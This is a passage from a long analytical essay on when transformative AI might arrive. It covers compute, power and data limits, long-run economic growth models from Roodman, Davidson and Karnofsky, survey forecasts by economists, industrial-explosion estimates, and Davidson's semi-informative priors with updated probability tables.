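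This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop by 2027, but a weaker one over longer periods. Going from 20% to full utilisation would give a fivefold gain, but nobody reaches 100%, and the gain would come only once, like those from the one-off features on Dettmers's list. Low utilisation also partly supports him, since arithmetic units are often idle because they are waiting for data.

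The two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026. They still disagreed about how much room is left, but both thought AI agents had become very useful. Fu considered them good enough to help write GPU kernels, the highly tuned programs that control how a chip does its calculations. Writing these is some of the hardest work in his field.

So far, 2026 has not looked like a plateau, given the acceleration that Epoch AI and METR found. AI can therefore improve quickly even when, in Dettmers's view, GPUs hardly do. His claim about chips could still be right, because better software can also speed up progress, and he gave scaling until the end of 2027.

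### Power, chips and data

Electricity is a common candidate for the next bottleneck. At 2023 prices, five years of power for an H100 cost only about a tenth as much as the chip. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost would rise by about 9%, which most buyers would accept. But building power stations and connecting them to data centres takes time, even for a company willing to pay almost anything. Ho and a different group of colleagues argued in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

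Memory can limit AI even when chips can do enough arithmetic. Companies run a large model on a group of closely connected chips, and the group's total memory affects how big a model they can offer at a reasonable price. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expected this limit to ease during 2026 as Google's Ironwood chips arrived in large numbers. The smallest Ironwood group has 256 chips and 50 terabytes of memory. Nesov thought these chips might allow models about ten times larger than before, with tens of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), by the end of 2026 or soon after. Two of the smallest groups could hold one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, which would take 1,250 H100s.

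Training data could run out too. In *Will scaling work*, an older essay written as a debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic calculates that developers would need 100,000 times more data than they have to reach human-level AI by scaling alone, and doubts that AI-generated data can fill the gap.

Since then, Dettmers's own research has given some reason for optimism, at least in programming. He and his colleagues told an AI model that working code contained a bug near some randomly chosen function, and recorded what it did to "fix" it. By varying the function and the type of bug, they could get 51,000 training examples from a program with 1,000 functions. A smaller model trained on examples made this way did as well as the larger model that produced them. But the larger model had learned its skills from other data, so the experiment doesn't show that AI-generated data can take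 a field well beyond what people have already written.

Someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day will have taken in fewer than half a billion by age 25. Large language models train on around ten trillion words or more, at least 20,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gave them a head start. Still, it shows that a system can reach general competence without reading most of the internet, and that the shortage of data is a problem with current training methods.

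Money sets a firmer limit over the next decade or two. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and that cost doubled every year, it would pass $1 trillion after ten years. Long before then, growth in spending would have to slow to something closer to the growth rate of the economy, and further progress would depend mostly on cheaper chips and better methods.

### How long each limit could last

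No known law of physics rules out machines with the brain's abilities. If one did, it would rule them out in 2126 as well as next year, because the laws of physics don't change. The limits of CMOS will last only as long as chipmakers depend on it, which could be a few decades or much longer. Shortages of power, memory and money usually last only years, because high prices encourage people to build more or find substitutes.

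At the illustrative yearly hazard of 1% used earlier, transformative AI has a 63% chance of arriving by 2126. If shortages made it impossible until 2040, that chance would fall only to 58%. If current chips turned out to be a dead end and a replacement took until 2080, it would fall to 37%. A serious delay would make a forecast of AGI by 2030 wrong, but only a much longer one would make arrival by 2126 very unlikely.

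## Ten thousand years of economic growth and the speed of physical change

Even if someone builds machines that can do most human work, the world may change slowly, because people would still have to put up factories, power stations and laboratories, and persuade each other to use them. Economic history is our longest record of how fast such things happen. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year, roughly a hundred times as fast as in the distant past.

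### Twelve thousand years of world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people times $400 a year each. By 2019 it had reached $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, and the latest took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

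The growth rate itself has risen. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used Roodman's data to find when the rate first passed three levels, each ten times the one before.

| Yearly growth | First passed | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | 23 years |

Annual economic growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about five hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If we naively extend the pattern, growth reaches 30% within a few decades, and the economy then doubles every two or three years.

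Recent decades alone don't show this acceleration. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* charts the same data twice on a logarithmic scale. The chart that starts in 1950 is close to a straight line, and the natural way to extend it is with more of the same. It is much harder to tell what comes next on the chart that starts in 5000 BCE, because the line bends upwards until it is nearly vertical.

### Growth that feeds on itself

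Exponential growth has a constant rate, so it can't produce a table like that one. Roodman's explanation is that a larger economy has more people and more resources for finding new ideas, and new ideas make it grow faster still. The simplest version of his model is:

growth rate = a × (output)^b

Here a is a constant, and b measures how strongly size affects growth. If b is 0, growth is exponential. Roodman's figures for his best-fitting curve imply a b of about 0.56, so doubling output makes growth about one and a half times as fast, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. If one doubling takes 30 years, the next takes about 20, then 14, then 9, and all the later doublings together take less than a century, however many there are.

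Roodman's curve reaches infinite output in 2047, but he doesn't believe this will happen. He points out that innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent infinite output, and he takes the result as a sign that the model stops working somewhere beyond the range of the data. When he added natural resources to a more detailed version, the economy grew rapidly, used up the resources faster than sunlight could renew them, and then collapsed.

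Roodman also built a version that includes chance, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. Half of the runs reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%. The median was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Those dates deserve little trust because the model predicted poorly in Roodman's own test. He fitted it to the data up to a given year, then compared the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated values, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. The four latest figures, all since 1990, were low compared with the predictions. On his best-fitting curve, the economy should have been growing by about 6% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged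 only 3.7% a year since 2000.

An earlier projection of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were apparently joking about the exact day, but the curve fit the past. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, and about eight billion people were alive when the predicted day passed.

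### How machines could bring the old feedback back

It is puzzling that growth sped up for so long and then stopped accelerating. Roodman illustrates the mechanism behind the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double the labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If they double the technology as well, each copy is twice as productive, and output quadruples. Technology has this effect because any number of factories can use the same idea, while two factories can't both use the same machine.

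The next generation has four times as much output to invest. Each input therefore grows by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output rises ninefold.

| Generation | Output, technology fixed | Output, technology growing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

The acceleration in the last column depends on output producing more of everything, including workers. For most of history it did, because more food meant more children survived. Then, from about 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, so new ideas made people richer instead of increasing their number. Davidson thinks this is the most likely reason growth stopped accelerating. Good ideas may also have become much harder to find.

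Davidson's main argument is that AI could keep a shortage of workers from limiting growth. In his plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the people who would gain the most from them. This raises output, but a second billion helps less, and by the tenth billion almost nobody is left to use them. In a textbook model where 60% of income goes to workers, doubling all the machines and buildings raises output by only 32%. But if the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles the workforce too, so output doubles, or more than doubles if some of the new machines do research. People can then invest the extra output in still more machines, just as larger harvests once fed more people.

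This requires AI capable enough to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. When Davidson put that assumption into standard economic models of the steady growth since 1900, they typically gave explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. At that pace, ten times today's, a decade of ordinary progress would happen in one year. Today's growth is about ten times as fast as growth in 1400, so the increase would be proportionally similar to the one since then, which included the industrial revolution.

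Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with a central estimate of about 25%. He got the 10% by multiplying two lower bounds: a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time, and a one in three chance that it then causes such growth. He thought a slowdown more likely, and gave about a 40% chance that by 2100 the economy will take around 50 years to double.

The 30% chance of human-level AI now looks low beside the forecasts of 2026. But the one-in-three chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth was a judgement about economics, and progress in AI since 2021 has done little to test it. If we raise the first figure to 90% and keep the second at one in three, the chance of explosive growth becomes 30%.

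### Eight thousand years at 2%

People who find 30% growth absurd usually think of 2 or 3% as the normal state of the world. Karnofsky worked out how long it could last. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

He then estimated the number of atoms in our galaxy. A high figure for its mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, which is 2 × 10^30 kilograms. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives

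(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30) ÷ (1.67 × 10^-27) ≈ 5 × 10^69 atoms.

After 8,200 years of growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's. People couldn't fetch more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time, because even light takes far longer to cross it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier, similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed faster growth. If the economy doubled every 15 years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200.

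Some readers objected that people might be able to keep getting richer without using more material, since a better song may need no more material than a worse one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky agreed that this is conceivable. A single new experience would be enough if people valued it at 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year. But someone who valued it that highly should be glad to accept almost certain death in exchange for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. He describes this as a reason to doubt such growth, and says he never meant to prove mathematically that it is impossible.

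Growth in energy use has much firmer limits. If it continued at 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years. The Earth would overheat long before then, because nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* reports that at about 2% a year, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

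Physics rules out endless growth in energy and materials, and very probably in the economy too, but it doesn't rule out a century of fast growth. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could double every year for at most 250 years before it reached the same limit on atoms, or every month for at most 20 years.

On the Earth alone, the heat limit would come much sooner. Energy use growing at about 2% a year would reach boiling point in four hundred years, after roughly a dozen doublings. If the economy doubled every year and energy use grew in proportion, that would take about twelve years. At 30% growth it would take about thirty. Explosive growth would therefore have to be short, unless people used energy much more efficiently or moved industry into space. But a dozen doublings would still multiply output about 4,000 times. By Roodman's figures, output grew only a hundredfold from 1820 to 2019,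 which is fewer than seven doublings.

Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stop, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a collapse, and that we should take all three seriously. He reports that a common response was "Call me in a few thousand years" in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*. That response is fair if the question is what will happen by 2126, because today's growth could continue for another 82 centuries before it reached his limit. If it were equally likely to end in any of them, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. The calculation shows that steady growth is temporary, which should make us less confident in it as a default, but we would need other evidence, such as evidence about AI, to expect it to end this century.

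### Doubts about the long record

The oldest figures are partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, wrote that they hadn't pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart. Davidson thinks the evidence also fits a roughly constant growth rate from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, followed by a single jump.

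Most research on long-run growth describes a jump around the industrial revolution, with particular causes, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. If that is right, there was never a smooth acceleration for AI to restore. Someone could still expect another jump, but they would have to argue for it separately.

The best evidence for the feedback between people and ideas comes from the economist Michael Kremer. He compared five regions of the world that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, their order from most to least technologically advanced matched the order of their original populations, as it should if more people produce more ideas. With five regions, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that the match could have another cause, since Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals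 for farming than Australia.

The more recent evidence is better, and it points to steady growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. None of these permanently sped up growth, though any of them might have seemed likely to. This is the strongest reason to expect growth to continue at about the same rate, at least over the next decade or two.

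Economists have found it hard to explain why growth has been so steady, however. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and it speeds up or dies away if the value is slightly different. Davidson finds it most convincing that ideas have become harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. The number of researchers can't keep growing that fast if population growth slows, as the United Nations projects. Without AI, he expects growth to fall during this century. The steady trend of the last 150 years may therefore be a poor guide to the next hundred, whether or not machines take over research.

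The record is also a poor basis for calling 30% growth impossible, although even China managed only about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, while it was copying technology that already existed elsewhere. An economist in 1400 or 1800 who ruled out growth beyond the observed range would have been wrong.

### Tasks that stay slow

Machines might do nearly everything and still leave a few essential tasks to people. Suppose people now spend a tenth of their working time on tasks no machine can do, and every product needs a fixed amount of this work. If machines took over the rest, everyone could move into the remaining tasks, and output could rise tenfold but no further. If the share were one hundredth, output could rise a hundredfold. Such a bottleneck limits the size of the economy, but the economy may grow a lot before reaching that limit. A tenfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of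 12% a year, faster than China's average between 1979 and 2018.

Other delays affect speed directly. Crops take a season to grow, new alloys need years of testing, and miners have to dig up metal before anyone can build machines from it. Davidson calls unforeseen bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to explosive growth. He gave less than even odds that any of them would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

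### Slow adoption

People also need time to reorganise around a new technology. Electric power is the standard example. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced their steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work. That often required a new building, as well as managers and workers who knew how to run it. Electrifying factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950.

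Davidson uses the same case to illustrate explosive growth. At ten times the pace, those 70 years would shrink to seven. Whether that could happen depends on what caused the delay. AI systems might redesign a factory in an afternoon, but they couldn't make its owner scrap a sound building, and it isn't clear they would help a town agree to a new power line.

Kapoor and colleagues build their position on this kind of delay. They chart views about AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the technology. Many heads of AI companies take only the first seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Oddly, some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing professions and rules.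 Kapoor and colleagues named their essay after the quadrant for people who take both seriously, and they think too few people are in it.

Their view is less conservative than it may sound. They point out that clinical trials hold up new drugs, and ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. They also criticise the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. People choose many of these obstacles and can remove them, so if reforms like these succeed, adoption could be much quicker than it was for electricity.

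Slow adoption is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will transform the economy by the early 2030s, but a much weaker objection to forecasts that it will do so within a century. If AGI arrived in 2035 and took as long to spread as electricity did, it would finish spreading in 2105. The industrial revolution also took generations, so a change of that size doesn't have to be quick.

### What economists expect

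In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to quantify this. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 400 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and took eight hours on average.

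Participants forecast US economic growth, both overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s. Participants also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that growth would exceed it. The last column shows the median of each.

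| Group | Overall | Rapid AI progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The median economist expected slower growth, even with machines that outdo people at most tasks, than America had between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4%. They did expect large effects on work. They thought the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed around ten million of the lost jobs to AI. They most often attributed the modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

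This conflicts sharply with Davidson's models, in which AI of roughly this kind leads to growth above 30%. The economists may be right that adoption takes decades, and the late 2040s are less than 20 years after the rapid scenario's date. They may also be relying on growth rates from the last century, which lacked the most important feature of this scenario, machine workers. No economy has ever had them, so neither the models nor the forecasts can be checked against past experience. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, although weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

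The survey's respondents disagreed about growth mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This fits Fisher and Severini's argument that the dispute is about how technological change works.

Growth figures can also miss a large change. In a footnote, Epoch AI quotes the claim that an economy could become fully automated and explode in every intuitive sense while its measured growth fell. This could happen if whatever machines made in vast amounts became so cheap that it counted for little in the total. Most of the measured economy would then consist of things that were still scarce. A forecast of 3.5% growth therefore does not necessarily mean that life in 2050 will feel familiar.

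### How hard it would be to build things

We can avoid the problems with growth figures by asking about particular technologies. Some researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, have suggested that within a year or two of taking over research, AI systems could develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, JS Denain and Anson Ho, giving their own views, pointed out that such claims depend on both how capable AI might become and how difficult the technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to make than an axe, whoever is making it. People have thought hard about AI's future capabilities, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult these technologies are to develop.

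One proposed method has three steps. Researchers would choose one technology and define it exactly, state their assumptions about AI (how many systems, how fast, and with what equipment), and estimate how long development would take. Tsiolkovsky did something similar for rockets and Clarke for satellites, but without machine labour. The estimates would be useful even without knowing what superintelligence would be like, because if a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

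Denain and Ho could name only one public example, the work of Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving. Binder uses official tables of what each American industry buys from every other industry to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce its own machines if labour were free. According to AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, he estimates that if machines did all the work, output could double about once a year, even without new inventions. Growth would be slower at first, because only a small part of today's economy makes machines. He estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second.

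The cost of robots helps explain the speed. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out repairs and electricity. Companies already sell humanoid robots for less than $30,000, but none that can do a typical worker's job.

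Energy sets a lower limit on the doubling time, which Binder examines in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. Building a solar panel takes energy, and the panel needs some time to produce that much. If it takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can replace themselves, even if everything else is free:

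shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

That is about a week for this panel. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because new panels start helping to build others immediately. Binder looked for the design with the shortest payback, using only known physical methods but allowing for decades of engineering improvements. He found a minimal system that robots could build and that could double in weeks.

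Such growth would soon run out of room. One square kilometre of panels that doubled every four weeks would cover nearly all the land on Earth after 27 doublings, or about two years. The payback time also sets only an upper limit on the speed of growth. It leaves out how long those decades of engineering would take and whether anyone would agree to the result. Binder argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back, but this is a political claim that we can't check with the same kind of calculation.

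Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure. In its first stage, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and in the third, tiny machines double in days or weeks. The agreement on one year is only mildly reassuring, because the field is small, its members know each other's work, and Roodman, Davidson, Karnofsky, Cotra and Binder have all worked for the same grantmaker.

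The most ambitious calculation of this kind is about space travel rather than AI. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be to send probes to every galaxy a spacecraft could ever reach. They took a probe design from the 1980s, added a procedure for taking planets apart for material, and worked through the physics. The probes would copy themselves wherever they landed, so people would need to launch only a tiny fraction of the final number. They estimated that humanity could start the project within decades, using amounts of energy and resources that would be modest for a civilisation that spans the stars.

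They wanted to show how strange it is that we see no sign of aliens if spreading across the universe is this easy. Aliens may be extremely rare, or such projects may be much harder than they look on paper. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth. Even if the probes worked, they would take a long time to cross the galaxy. A probe that left in 2080 at half the speed of light would have travelled only 23 light years by 2126. That is far enough to pass the nearest stars, but the galaxy is more than 100,000 light years across.

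## Estimating the chance from almost no information: Davidson's calculation of 2021

People often reject a claim as too wild before they can say what is wrong with it. Karnofsky thinks there is usually an argument behind this reaction: some simple way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener can reply that there may be millions of startups and almost none end up like Google. If someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener can reply that colleges have lasted for centuries. Neither reply settles the question, but each suggests a prior, the probability we give a claim before considering the detailed evidence. A claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence to be believed.

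In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Anyone who finds these figures implausible can identify the simple view that makes them seem unlikely and quantify it. Two such views rest on the steady growth of the economy and the failed promises of early AI researchers, but both are weaker objections than they first appear. A third starts from the number of centuries in human history.

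### How many centuries can be the most important?

Karnofsky also gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century ever for humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar claim in 2011, writing that "We live during the hinge of history." In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make this claim precise. He measured a time's influence by how much good people can expect to do by using their resources directly rather than investing them for later, and concluded that ours is quite unlikely to be the most influential time.

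One of his arguments treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If people settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be 10^6 ÷ 10^24, or one in a million trillion.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that this depends on assuming a vast future. If we are unsure how long humanity will last, we can't just take the average number of people or centuries to come and divide one by it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more follow. About 900,000 centuries remain on average, which suggests a chance of 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is automatically the most important of those that remain, so the correct figure is

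0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 10%.

MacAskill's definition assumes a long future, so his tiny probability does follow from it. Mogensen objects that people who call our time critical usually do so because they fear humanity won't last that long.

Karnofsky worked out a version of this argument against his own view. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, any one century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

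He answered that this century is plainly not typical. For most of human history there were few people and their technology hardly changed, but the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are also among the first people, and so better placed to affect what follows. He suggested a 10% chance that people will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His own estimate was still more than a hundred times higher, and he accepted that he needed further evidence to justify it.

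AI isn't more likely to arrive in a century just because that century is unusual. A time of fast growth could be unusual because of genetic engineering or nuclear war. Karnofsky's most relevant point is that people began trying to build AI less than a century ago, which is the fact Davidson's calculation uses.

### A different and weaker claim

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important century. Other centuries could also bring changes as large as the industrial revolution. If AI is the first of ten such changes, each in a different century, this century might have only a one in ten chance of being the most important of the ten.

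Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ. He gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance by 2100. If it arrives, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Using 50% for each of the last two steps, the chance of all three is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 17%, compared with two-thirds for the first alone. He linked the claims because he thought AI might speed up progress so much that many of the later revolutions happen in the same century.

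A reader can therefore fully accept MacAskill's conclusion and still expect transformative AI by 2126. The low prior applies to the claim that ours is the most important century of all, which the forecast doesn't require.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule of rejecting claims like his because they sound grand. Somebody has to live in the most important century, and such a rule would mislead them. But if people in a thousand centuries all followed it, those in 999 of them would be right. Whether to follow it depends on how much worse it is to miss the one real case than to raise 999 false alarms.

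### Laplace and the sunrise

A few months before his report on economic growth, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the chance of AGI from as little information about AI as possible. By AGI, he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet.

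His starting point was a problem posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is absurdly confident after only three days. Laplace instead began by treating every possible daily chance of a sunrise, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and then adjusted for what the observer had seen. The result is a simple rule:

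chance of a sunrise tomorrow = (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

It is as if the observer had already seen one day with a sunrise and one without before starting to count.

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years in a row, so the rule gives a 65/66 chance that they fail again in the next year, 66/67 in the year after, and so on. Multiplying the fractions for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 cancels most of the terms and leaves 65/81, or about an 80% chance of failing in every one of those years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

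Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given the researchers at Dartmouth far too high a chance of building AGI: 50% in the first year and 91% within ten. Even Herbert Simon, in 1965, allowed twenty years. The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance within the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

### Choosing a more realistic first year

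Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Davidson built this into the rule. He replaced the first-year chance of 1/2 with 1/V, where V can be any number above 1. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(V + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure as before gives the chance of success within the next m years:

chance = m ÷ (V + n + m − 1)

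At the start, there is an even chance of success within V − 1 years. Davidson's central choice for V was 300. After 64 years without success, the chance of success over the next 16 years is then 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%, and the chance over the next 80, up to 2100, is 80 ÷ 443, or about 18%.

He arrived at 300 by comparing AGI with four other groups of problems.

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests |
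|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 (cautious) and 1/50 (optimistic) |
| All the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the top row the most relevant. He listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, but allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He set the limit in the next row because a much higher chance, applied to every such project, would predict an implausible number of world-changing inventions within a decade. He had the best data for mathematical conjectures but thought they were the least like AGI.

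The row on past technologies quantifies the feeling that AGI is too wild, based on how rare changes on that scale are. Davidson counted two past transformations, gave more weight to years in which technology advanced faster, and arrived at a limit of 1/130. Even with V at 130 and 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance over the following century is sizeable, at 100 ÷ 299, or about one in three.

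Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting researchers and computing power

In another version of the calculation, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as one attempt, because a year in which a hundred thousand people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, the answer would be the same as before. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year.

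At that rate, each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as an ordinary year. The 64 failed years then count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With V still at 300, the chance is 40 ÷ 499, or 8%, twice the figure from counting years. It is higher because the extra future attempts raise the chance by more than the extra past failures lower it.

A third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To compare computing power with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better methods had cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44. That is between five and six halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

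He also had to forecast spending. Training GPT-3 in 2020 had cost about $4.6 million, and he assumed that by 2036 the largest training run would cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion, with the price of computing falling a hundredfold. This gave about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. (The low end of his range is already out of date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train.)

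Davidson raised the 10% figure to 15% after adding some speculative comparisons with biology. One comparison gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which is about 10^24 FLOP on Carlsmith's central figure. Another uses an estimate of 10^41 FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. In that comparison, failures count only once training runs reach 10^21 FLOP, the amount one brain performs in two weeks, so there are very few to take into account.

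Davidson combined the versions by giving each 30% of the weight and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely by 2020. In a simpler case, someone who initially gives equal weight to first-year chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000 should, after 64 years of failure, give 39% to the first and 61% to the second. The table shows his combined results, with the range from his most cautious to his most aggressive assumptions.

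| AGI by | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

### The same calculation from the end of 2026

By Davidson's definition, nobody has yet built AGI. If that is still true at the end of 2026, the number of failed years will be 70. The next table uses the version of the calculation that counts years. The middle columns give the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, calculated as of the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, and the last column gives the chance by the end of 2126.

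| First-year chance | By 2036, from 2020 | By 2036, from 2026 | By 2126, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 46% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 is lower in 2026 than it was in 2020 because fewer years are left. Six more years of failure hardly affect the longer forecast. With V at 300, the chance over the next hundred years was 21.6% at the end of 2020 and will be 21.3% at the end of 2026. Davidson calculated that his combined estimate for 2036 would likewise fall, from 8% to 4.6%, if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

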